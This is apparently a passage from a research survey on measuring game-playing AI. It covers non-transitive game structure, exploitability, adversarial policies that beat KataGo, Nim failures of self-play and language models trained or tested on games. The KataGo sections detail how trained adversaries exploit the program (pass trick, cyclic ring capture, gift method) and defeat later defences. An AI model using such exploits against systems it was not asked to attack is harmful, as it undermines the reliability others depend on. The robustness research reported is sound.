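Czarnecki and colleagues give a more general account of when the variety of opponents matters. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height is overall strength and width is the number of strategies of similar strength that beat one another in cycles. The bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to everything. The middle is widest because many styles work at middling skill and each has a counter. The shape narrows again toward the upper end, where results depend more on skill than on style.

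To measure the width, they find a Nash equilibrium, a mixture of strategies that no opponent can beat on average, and group its strategies into a layer. They remove that layer and repeat the process with the remaining strategies. Large layers mean that players need many different strategies that cover one another's weaknesses.

They found the shape in nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on tiny boards, mostly by sampling about 1,000 simple programs per game. The StarCraft II data came from AlphaStar's league, so the data reflect the league more than the game. Games between people show a similar pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds the most cycles at ratings of about 1,300 to 1,700, and *JiangJun* (2023) finds the same shape in online games of xiangqi (Chinese chess). Blotto, where players secretly divide units among several fields, does not fit,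 because its layers keep growing as play gets stronger.

The picture implies that a learner of middling skill needs many varied opponents, while a stronger one needs fewer. Czarnecki and colleagues tested this by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a group with the weakest strategy that could beat the group on average. Small groups cycled, but above a critical size, training reached the best strategies in almost every experiment. Starting from human games, as AlphaStar did, also helps because the learner begins above much of the widest part.

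Testing a program of middling skill also requires a varied pool of opponents, since it may beat one opponent only because its style happens to work against that opponent's. At the highest skill levels, a few strong opponents should give a more reliable ranking, though even very strong players, such as KataGo, can have serious weaknesses.

### What makes a win rate against people valid

The 2–0 win over OG is weak evidence by itself, because an evenly matched team would win both games a quarter of the time. Irpan (2019) also notes that one ranking placed OG only about 11th at the time, although he doubts that it mattered. OpenAI Five's record from October 2018 onwards is better evidence. It won all twelve of its listed games against four professional teams, which a team with an even chance in each game would do about once in 4,000 attempts.

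AlphaStar played 30 games per race, which also leaves a wide margin of error. Under Blizzard's formula, the standard error of a rating from that many games is at least 130 points. The 227-point gap between the Protoss and Terran agents could easily be due to chance, but their lead of more than 2,000 points over the imitation-only version is too large for that.

A ladder rank compares a player only with others on the same ladder. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of 90,000 players on one server, which still leaves about 180 above it. This result shows that AlphaStar was much better than ordinary ranked players, but not that it could beat the best professionals in a long match.

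Vinyals and colleagues say there is no accepted notion of fairness for real-time games between people and machines. OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, close to the typical human time of 250 milliseconds. But it received all the visible information at once as data, while human players have to click to see some of it. Both sides played without 100 of the game's heroes, but this hurt the professionals more, because much of what they knew about the game no longer helped them.

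Opponents also need time to adapt. The average Arena team played just over two games, so the 99.4% win rate mostly measures how OpenAI Five did against people who had barely played it. AlphaStar played anonymously, which kept opponents from preparing for it. This made its rating a fairer estimate of ordinary ladder strength, but it also prevented opponents from finding and reusing a weakness. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test does "not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". MaNa said that, as a professional, he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

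## Go and Nim: weaknesses that self-play ratings did not show

AlphaStar played its ladder games anonymously, so they did not test how it would do against an opponent with time to study it. Researchers have run that test on Go programs by training an opponent solely to beat one fixed player. The best-known target is KataGo, which plays ordinary Go better than any human. In 2022, KataGo lost nearly all its games to an opponent trained this way, even though beginners can beat that opponent. In a few simpler games, perfect play is known, so researchers can compare a self-taught program with it directly.

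### Exploitability

The best response to a player is whichever strategy scores most against it. A player's exploitability is the gap between the score that perfect play guarantees and the score the player gets against its best response:

exploitability = v* − v(π, b(π))

Here π is the player's strategy, b(π) is the best response to it, v is the player's average score, and v* is the score that perfect play guarantees. Researchers usually average the figure over both seats.

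In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v* is 0. Someone who always picks rock scores −1 against an opponent who always picks paper, so their exploitability is 1, the highest possible. Someone who picks at random has an exploitability of 0. These two players break even on average when they play each other, so their results do not show that one is much easier to beat.

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) found a similar gap in Leduc poker, a toy version of poker. A program that had trained for 100,000 games lost 0.72 chips a game to a nearly perfect player, but about 2.2 to an opponent trained specifically against it. The exact best response would win about 2.4 chips a game, and by this measure the program was slightly worse than a player who acts at random.

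Calculating exploitability exactly requires going through every position the game can reach. This is barely feasible for the simplest common form of two-player Texas hold'em, which has about 10^14 decision points, and infeasible for Go, which has about 10^170. Researchers therefore freeze the player and train an opponent against it with ordinary reinforcement learning. The best response would do at least as well as this opponent, whose score is therefore a lower bound on exploitability.

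A high score for the trained opponent proves that the player has a weakness, but a low score is only weak evidence that it has none. For example, Timbers and colleagues trained opponents against their own replica of AlphaZero in chess. The opponents could beat an early version of the replica but not later ones. The researchers think the opponents never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from.

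Exploitability is also a crude measure for games like chess and Go. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training it takes to find the exploit.

In Go, the study's trained opponent beat the AlphaZero replica however much the replica searched, by exploiting how computers score the game. Human players agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them, but most computer versions count every stone left on the board. The replica predicted a win until the game ended, and under human scoring it would have won. A later version of the study reported that the opponent won 90% of games against the replica without search and 65% when the replica searched 800 positions per move.

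### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). There was more evidence of KataGo's strength than of the replica's. The KataGo project rates its networks by playing them against one another, but KataGo had also beaten two outside programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

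The attacking program, which Wang and colleagues call the adversary, learned much as AlphaZero does, with three changes:

1. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. Training used only the adversary's own moves, so that it learned to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
2. When its search looked ahead to KataGo's turns, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply.
3. It started against an early, weak version of KataGo. Once it was winning more than half its games (later, three quarters), it moved on to a stronger version, and finally to the strongest version with more and more search.

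The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its internal settings. During games, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

**The pass trick.** The adversary's first method resembled the one that beat the AlphaZero replica. It took a small corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board. KataGo treated those stones as dead and passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Under the computer rules that KataGo had trained with, the scattered stones kept it from scoring the empty space around them. On average, KataGo predicted after its last move that it would win by about 134 points, but it lost by 86 when the adversary passed.

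An attack trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. This is weak evidence of a serious problem, because the attack stopped working once KataGo searched 32 positions per move, and human players would have awarded those games to KataGo.

**The cyclic trick.** Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The first adversary lost every game against this version, so they trained a new one, which found a weakness that has nothing to do with scoring. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary worked in three steps:

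1. It placed a small group of stones and let KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones formed a ring.
2. It surrounded the ring from the outside.
3. It filled the remaining empty points next to the ring and captured all of it, which usually decided the game.

A human player would save the ring by capturing the small group inside it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before it lost the ring.

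The table shows how often this adversary won. KataGo plays better than the best humans from about 128 visits, meaning positions searched per move.

| KataGo's search | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

The last figure could be off by about 12 percentage points because it comes from only 50 games. Searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on good home hardware, so more search is not a practical defence. Wang and colleagues also took five positions in which KataGo had made its losing mistake and let it search a billion positions from each, and it chose a losing move every time.

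Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing that Wang and colleagues estimated was used to train KataGo, or 10% by a later estimate. A version trained with about half as much computing as this adversary already won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits.

The adversary is a poor Go player. One of its developers, a novice, beat it, and after more than 2,300 public games the online server KGS ranked it at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. This creates a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues count this against the spinning-top hypothesis, which predicts that cycles become rarer as skill increases. But the hypothesis mainly describes cycles among players of similar strength, and this cycle includes both a near-beginner and the strongest player. Any single rating scale would give the adversary practically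 no chance against KataGo.

Matches against outside programs would not have exposed the weakness either, because other programs that learned by self-play share it. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which even the best humans almost never beat. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 against the strongest KataGo bot on KGS. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat any opponent. Others have since used the trick against several more top programs.

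### Attempts to fix KataGo

David Wu, KataGo's creator, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which the cyclic trick was under way. The original adversary then won none of its 50 games against a new network that searched only 32 positions per move. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it then won 47% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, still using a form of the cyclic trick.

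Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested Wu's defence on later versions of KataGo and also tested two other defences. One of these was a nine-round arms race. In each round, they trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest in self-play, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.

The other defence was a new type of network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between nearby points. Wu suspected that it judged whether a group was safe by a local method that fails on large rings. Members of the attacking team had tried networks with a wider view and had seen no improvement, according to the online discussion *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a transformer, which can relate distant points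 directly.

They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The last column gives the adversary's total training as a share of the defender's.

| Defence | New adversary's method | Defender's visits | Adversary's win rate | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
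| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, last adversary of the race | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, separately trained | 512 | 81% | 5% |
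| Transformer network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift method, which was new, KataGo gave away two stones as if it could take one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position made the recapture illegal.

All the defences made KataGo harder to beat. After the arms race, KataGo nearly always beat the adversaries it had trained against when it searched at least 16 positions. The separately trained adversary in the table won only 4% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions. But each defence worked much better against known adversaries than against new ones. The rings in the new attacks differed in size, position and the shape of the stones inside them, but a human would find them all about equally easy to handle. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings rather than rings in general.

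Training the adversary against the transformer took more than four times as much computing in total as training the transformer itself, because the transformer had trained only briefly. The result still shows that convolution is not the only cause of the weakness. The transformer also lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play itself, since an opponent with the same weaknesses never creates the positions that would expose them.

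*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests a later design, which mixes the two types of network, against the cyclic adversary. Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust but still vulnerable. Wu also added positions from two of the newer attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024, but the larger-ring adversary in the table beat the version released that May.

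### Whether the worst case matters

These weaknesses arguably hardly affect how well KataGo plays in practice, because games between people, or between ordinary programs, rarely contain such rings. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. He chose it because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", as Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. He lost the first game and won the next two, concentrating on territory and avoiding fights in the last. Afterwards he said he still couldn't be confident of beating it consistently with two stones, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

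The version of KataGo that had gone through the arms race was also somewhat weaker in normal games. The original won 66% of the games between them, a lead of about 115 Elo points.

KataGo's self-play rating correctly indicated that it would beat any human in ordinary games. But that rating is an average over the positions that copies of KataGo reach against each other. An opponent who knows KataGo's weakness can steer the game toward other positions, as Pelrine did without help from a program.

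Long use without trouble is also weak evidence that a program is reliable. Amateurs and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before they did. Many people also use KataGo to analyse their games, and in a ring position it can rate the losing side as almost certain to win. Such worst-case errors matter little for predicting ordinary matches, but they matter a lot to anyone who relies on the program being right in every position.

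The reply also assumes that a strong program makes mistakes only in rare positions. Nobody can check this in general for Go, because the right move is often unknown, but in Nim it is always known.

### Nim: a rising rating and wrong moves

In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter on the board wins. The nim-sum shows who is winning. When the heap sizes are written in binary, one above the other, the nim-sum has a 1 for each column with an odd number of 1s and a 0 for each column with an even number. If the nim-sum is 0, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win by making a move that brings it to 0.

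Take heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

| Heap | Binary |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 |
| 3 | 0011 |
| 5 | 0101 |
| 5 | 0101 |
| 9 | 1001 |
| Nim-sum | 1011 |

The nim-sum is not zero, so the player to move can win. The only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of 9, which leaves 2 (0010 in binary) and gives every column an even number of 1s.

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The five starting heaps held 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, and the larger boards added heaps of 11 and 13. They calculated each new version's self-play Elo rating from games against all its predecessors. They also compared the network's moves and position evaluations with the nim-sum, which the program had no access to and could not influence.

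| Heaps | Possible positions | Self-play rating | How often the network knew who was winning | Network's choice of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | Rose quickly | About 90% | Much better than random |
| 6 | 46,080 | Rose more slowly | Over 60% | Closer to random |
| 7 | 645,120 | Rose, then stalled after about 420 rounds | About 50% | Almost the same as random |

On the seven-heap Nim board, the self-play rating rose for hundreds of rounds while the network judged positions no better than chance. Its training error also kept falling, because the network was getting better at fitting its own search results and games. Zhou and Riis think it memorised positions that came up often in self-play.

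A program that reaches perfect play also stops gaining rating points against its predecessors, so someone who couldn't calculate the nim-sum could not have told from the stalled rating whether the program had mastered the game or had stopped learning before mastering it.

The network failed even on the five-heap board. In the position above, it gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight counters from the heap of 9, which loses. The search could not correct this because it concentrates on moves that the network rates highly. It tried the winning move only once in 65,536 simulations and about nine times in more than four million. On a six-heap position, the network gave its wrong choice a lower probability, and the search did find the winning move after 65,536 simulations. At the start of the seven-heap game, taking seven counters from the heap of 11 wins, but after four million simulations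 the search had spent only about 1% of them on that move, less than an even split among the 49 legal moves would give it.

Nim is hard for neural networks because each column of the nim-sum depends on parity, or whether the number of 1s is odd or even, and adding or removing a single 1 changes the parity. If you cover a small part of a Nim board, the rest gives no information about who is winning, whereas most of a chess or Go position usually gives a good idea.

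Zhou and Riis ran two more experiments to test this explanation. In the first, they replaced the network with a table that had a separate entry for each position, and on the five-heap board the table chose moves about twice as accurately. In the second, they removed parity from the game by changing the rules so that each player owned certain heaps, and the same network learned the best strategy within ten rounds.

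Zhou and Riis tested small programs and do not claim that no AlphaZero-style program could master Nim. But the problem also occurs in chess at a much larger scale. In a game against Stockfish, Leela Chess Zero missed a forced checkmate in five moves and still couldn't find it after searching more than a million positions.

### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis use these results to distinguish two levels of skill. A champion gets the best possible result against any opponent from the normal starting position. An expert finds a best move in every position that legal play can reach.

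One of their examples is a Nim board with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the heap of two. Each later turn removes one of the 100 remaining heaps, so the opponent takes the first and the first player takes the last. A program can become a champion by memorising that single opening move. To be an expert, it must also know what to do if the heap of two remains after some of the others are gone. It should take both counters from that heap if the number of heaps of one is even, and only one counter from it if the number is odd, so it has to learn parity.

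Zhou and Riis treat self-play Elo as a champion measure and the accuracy of the network's moves as an expert measure. By their strict definition, a champion has zero exploitability from the starting position. KataGo is not even a champion in this sense, because the adversary beats it from an empty board with either colour.

### Hex: ratings with a perfect player as the anchor

When a perfect player exists, its rating can be set to zero so that other ratings measure distance from perfect play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) did this for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The perfect player was MoHex, an older program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

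Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 versions during training. He ran 1,024 games between each pair of versions and calculated Elo ratings from the results. Then he played the top versions against MoHex and shifted the ratings so that perfect play was at 0.

A program rated −50 on this scale is about 50 points short of perfect play and would win about 43% of its games against a perfect player if the two took turns to move first. If a program's rating levels off at 0, it has mastered the game by this measure, whereas a program that levels off at −800 is still far from perfect play. Jones's best programs reached about 0 on every board, and on 9×9 this took under three hours on one graphics card. Because the zero is fixed, he could also measure how the computing needed for perfect play grows with board size. It rose about sevenfold each time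 the board gained one row and one column.

The anchor removes one source of doubt, but most versions never played MoHex, so their ratings still depend on the assumption that rating differences add up. Matching a perfect player also doesn't prove that a program is perfect. Perfect play guarantees the best result the position allows, but it doesn't try to induce mistakes, so when MoHex starts from a theoretically lost position, it may not find the replies that would confuse its opponent. Similarly, the nearly perfect poker player won less than a third of what the best response would have won. A program could match MoHex over 128 games, as Jones's best ones did, and still have a weakness that a trained adversary would find.

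Perfect players are also rare. Jones stopped at 9×9 because MoHex cannot play perfectly on anything larger.

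## Language models trained on games: does the gain reach other tasks?

Researchers who train language models on games such as tic-tac-toe hope the practice will improve the models' general reasoning. The game score is only a proxy for this, and the real test is whether the models also improve at mathematics, science questions or programming that they did not practise.

### SPIRAL: three small games and eight outside tests

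Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained small language models on three two-player text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a poker game with three cards) and Simple Negotiation, in which the players trade resources. They chose the games to exercise spatial reasoning, probability and strategic planning respectively. The training is self-play:

1. One model plays both sides. On each turn it writes out its reasoning and then a move.
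2. When the game ends, the game software gives the winner +1 and the loser −1, or both 0 for a draw. There is no reward before that.
3. Training makes the winner's responses more likely and the loser's less likely, including the written reasoning.

The cycle ran 400 times. Because one side often has a built-in advantage, such as the first move in tic-tac-toe, Liu and colleagues kept a running average b of the results for each side of each game, and trained on

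A = R − b

where R is the result. If the first player averages 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the models stopped reasoning. Their responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and their scores on outside tests fell from 44% to 40%.

As in *PyTAG*'s tabletop games, the self-play win rate gave little information about progress. At the start of training, the model won 52.3% of games against its version from 16 steps earlier, and near the end it won 50.9%. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the opponent kept pace with the model.

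The useful evidence came from eight public benchmarks that the game training did not use. Six contain mathematics problems, many from competitions. The other two are GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. The models could not influence which answers counted as correct. They may have seen some of the questions in their original training, but that would have raised their scores both before and after the game training.

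The table gives average scores in percent. In the model names, "4B" means four billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A base model has learned to predict text but has had little or no training in following instructions.

| Model | Before | After imitating expert games | After self-play | Gain from self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 10.1 |
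| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 | 1.4 |

The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points. Llama, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained only 2 points although it started with the lowest score. The DeepSeek model, which had already been trained on reasoning problems, gained 1.4. Earlier training therefore seems to affect the gain more than room for improvement does.

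Liu and colleagues ran three kinds of control:

- **Imitation.** Some models trained on 25,000 games played by a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, instead of playing for themselves. This gave the two Qwen models more than half of the self-play gain.
- **Fixed opponents.** Training against an opponent that moved at random failed altogether. Training against a fixed language model helped at first and then levelled off. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the learner's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its outside scores improved less than with self-play.
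- **A single game.** Qwen3-4B-Base reached 43.4 after training on Kuhn poker alone. Adding the other two games brought it to 44.5, so variety contributed about one point of the 10.5.

### What carried over

Liu and colleagues think the models learned ways of reasoning that also work in mathematics. For example, a Kuhn poker player who holds the lowest card and faces a bet can compare folding, which loses one chip, with calling, which loses two. A model can work through an equation case by case in the same way, trying n = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

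To test this, the researchers had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, look for three such patterns in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, pattern recognition in 35% and 45%, and expected-value calculation in 78% and 28%. The average mathematics score rose from 31.2 to 39.6 over the same training. These figures are suggestive but do not show that the patterns caused the gain, because a model that writes fuller solutions for any reason will probably use more case analysis.

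The paper's game results suggest a simpler explanation for part of the gain. Much of what the base model learned from games was probably how to work through a task and give a usable answer, which instruction training also teaches. This would explain why the already trained models gained so little. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a player choosing moves at random won 24.5%. It also did worse than random at Kuhn poker. The comparison model with ordinary instruction training won 57.6% on average across six games, and the model trained on all three games won 59.5%.

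The evidence that each game teaches its own skill is also mixed. Liu and colleagues trained three specialists, each on one game, and had them play each other at unfamiliar games. At Pig Dice, a game about when to stop rolling, the poker specialist won 91.7% of its games and the negotiation specialist won 1.1%. But against Gemini 2.0 Flash, all three won about 98% of their Pig Dice games, and their win rates at the other two unfamiliar games were within three points of each other.

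### Video games, puzzles and search

Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, tested a much wider range of games. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 tasks, including mazes, dungeon exploration and arcade games, all shown as grids of text symbols. Most were single-player, and the game program computed the reward. The model's average reward on new instances of the same tasks rose from 0.012 to 0.319, on a scale from −1 to 1.

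They then tested the model on tasks outside the collection. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Test | Before | After | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym (short reasoning problems) | 56.04% | 63.48% | +7.44 (6.55 to 8.34) |
| MathArena (mathematics competitions) | 78.55% | 78.42% | −0.14 (−2.46 to 2.19) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 9.60% | 7.20% | −2.40 (−4.80 to 0.00) |
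| SWE-bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 7.99% | 8.85% | +0.87 (−1.56 to 3.30) |

The model improved clearly only on Reasoning Gym. Eight of that benchmark's 31 tasks are games, but the model also improved on the other 23. Part of the improvement may come from hitting the length limit less often, which happened in 22.55% of the model's answers before training and 6.54% afterwards. Creus Castanyer and colleagues do not claim to know how much of the gain this explains.

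Other experiments also found transfer, though often to some tasks and not others:

- In *lmgame-Bench* (2025), training on the puzzle games Sokoban and Tetris improved results on Blocksworld, a planning problem about stacking blocks, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site.
- *Play to Generalize* (2025) trained a 7B model that reads images on the arcade game Snake and a rotation puzzle. It improved on visual mathematics questions and outperformed models trained specifically for such reasoning.
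- *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained models on alternatives that a search had ranked. Qwen3-4B-Base tripled its win rate at unfamiliar games, from 15% to 45%, and raised its average on six mathematics benchmarks from 24.1 to 36.6.
- *PuzzleCraft* (2025) found no transfer between its three image puzzles. Training on one improved that puzzle but not the other two.

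The *PuzzleCraft* result is a reason not to assume that training on one task helps with similar ones. Its puzzles involve reassembling, matching and rotating pictures, and a person might expect practice at one to help with the others.

*Stratagem* (2026) attributes the problem to the reward, which is the same whether the model won through generally useful reasoning or a trick that works only in that game. It adds rewards for reasoning that is abstract and develops during play, and reports gains in mathematics, general reasoning and programming. This gives up some of the advantage of games, because the reward no longer depends only on the exact result of the game.

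### Compared with training on mathematics

Creus Castanyer and colleagues also used the same method to train copies of the same model on 100 mathematics problems and on 100 programming problems. On Reasoning Gym, the game version scored 63.48%, the mathematics version 62.29% and the programming version 58.98%.

The game version's 1.19-point lead over the mathematics version is fragile. It appeared when answers could run to about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The mathematics version was ahead at limits of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, and there was no clear difference at 16,000. When a problem counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, the mathematics version scored 74.74% and the game version 74.19%, which is also not a clear difference. Each version was trained only once, so another run could reverse the order.

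The mathematics training was also unusually small. It used 100 fixed problems, and the model's reward levelled off quickly, while the games could produce new situations for every attempt. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used 48,000 mathematics problems. The GlyphBench result therefore shows that training on 100 games can help with short reasoning puzzles about as much as training on 100 mathematics problems, but not that games can replace full-scale mathematics training.

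*REASONING GYM* (2025) compared several kinds of training with three runs each. Models trained on games improved by 21.8% on algebra and 13.1% on cognition puzzles, while models trained on algorithmic exercises improved by 29.1% on algebra and 22.3% on geometry. The game-trained models made little progress at the games themselves, so their algebra gains did not come from mastering the games. A rising game score may therefore be a poor measure of how much a model is learning that carries over to other tasks.

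*SPIRAL* provides another rough comparison. The DeepSeek model scored 60.4 before it played any games, while Qwen3-8B-Base scored 49.6 after game training. They started from different base models, but the gap suggests that ordinary reasoning training achieves far more than training on three small games.

### Arenas where language models play each other

Games can also be used only to test language models, not to train them. In 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, opened Game Arena, where language models from different companies play each other. Google's launch announcement, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, describes games as a "robust signal" of models' "general problem-solving intelligence". It also concedes that Stockfish or AlphaZero would beat every leading language model, which shows that great skill at a game does not require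 general ability. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, announced two more games, poker and the social deduction game Werewolf, to test calculated risk and "soft skills" such as negotiation.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the first results. In chess, each pair of models played 40 games. A model received the position and the earlier moves but no list of legal moves, and it lost the game after four failed attempts to make a legal move. The chess rating therefore partly measures whether a model can keep track of the board. In poker, each pair played 20,000 hands, playing every deal twice with the seats swapped to reduce the effect of luck.

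| Model | Chess rating | Poker winnings (big blinds per 100 hands) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1,325 | −15.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1,297 | +5.5 |
| o3 | 1,009 | +29.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | −19.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 |

The best model at chess lost money at poker, while Claude Opus 4.5, near the bottom in chess, won money. The rank correlation between the chess and poker columns is about 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. This figure is rough because there are only nine models, but the two rankings should have been much closer if each game mainly measured general problem-solving.

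Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, extended the arena to ten games and 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They fit one rating per model to all the results, using essentially the Elo formula and weighting each game equally. They keep the scale steady as new models arrive by fixing the average rating of 15 unchanged models. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 356.

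An overall rating can hide large differences between games. Claude Opus 5 was eighth overall and sixth in both checkers and Dots and Boxes, but 26th in chess. GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating as Opus 5 in the first release, but Sol's chess rating is 442 points higher, while Opus 5 had better results in their other board-game matches. Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that their rating assumes one underlying strength across all the games and depends on which models and games they include.

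The game software decides each result, but models are rated mostly against other language models, so a rating mainly shows how a model compares with the others in the pool. For chess, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also had the models play Stockfish at several strengths to estimate their ratings outside the pool. Google employees run the arena, and Google's models lead it. DeepMind similarly ran AlphaZero's matches, but here the software that runs the games is public.

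Studies that compare other game tests with standard benchmarks disagree about how closely they match:

- *LLM CHESS* (2025) found a correlation of 0.686 between chess ratings and scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The reported p-value of 0.0888 implies only about seven models, too few to rule out chance.
- *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (2025), which tests models on elimination games, found a correlation of just 0.3675 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.
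- *lmgame-Bench* compared eight models and found that Sokoban scores tracked mathematics and programming scores closely.
- *Game2Real-Bench* (2026) found a strong correlation between reasoning about pictures of games and reasoning about real-world images.

Even a strong correlation between scores on games and on real-world tasks would not show that practice at games helps, because models with more training of every kind tend to do better on both. *Game2Real-Bench* tested one form of transfer directly by showing models a solved game example before a real-world question, and their accuracy fell by 1.34 points on average.

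### General skill or a better game player

One view is that many varied games could build general skill, because no single trick works in all of them and a model has to learn to plan, weigh risks and adapt. Gains on mathematics in *SPIRAL* and the search experiment, and on the non-game tasks of Reasoning Gym, support this view. All of these gains came without mathematics problems in training. The evidence for variety itself is weaker. Two extra games added only a point in *SPIRAL*, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues did not compare their 100 games with a smaller number.

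The opposite view is that game training mostly makes a model better at games. The *PuzzleCraft* result and the flat scores on MathArena and SWE-bench support this view. The arena results also show that a model can be strong at one game and weak at another, so even skill at games is not very general.

Game training seems to teach an undertrained model useful habits, such as reasoning before answering and finishing in time, and perhaps some methods, such as checking cases. These help with short problems that have definite answers. There is little evidence so far that they help with longer work, or that game training adds much to a model that already has them.

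*SPIRAL*, *GlyphBench*, *Play to Generalize*, *PuzzleCraft* and the search experiment all trained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Even within that range, the gains were smaller for models with more earlier training. This matters for frontier models, the strongest available, which have had a great deal of such training. In the search experiment, Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on already scored close to the top of the mathematics tests, which left little room to measure transfer.

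Frontier models have become much better at games. GPT-5.2 was fourth in chess among the nine models in the table above, but 20th of 39 in the later ranking. These ratings cannot show whether training on games improved the models' other abilities, because developers train them on many kinds of task together. Finding out would require training two copies of a strong model, one with games and one without, and testing both on tasks neither had practised.

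## Language models that set their own problems: program-checked and self-judged answers

*SPIRAL* used the rules of three small games to determine which of a model's responses to reinforce in training. Someone has to choose and program each game, and a few games can teach a model only a limited amount. Another approach is to let a language model write its own training problems, mostly in programming and mathematics. A program can check the answers to problems about computer code, but the model has to judge its own answers to many other problems.

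### A proposer and a solver

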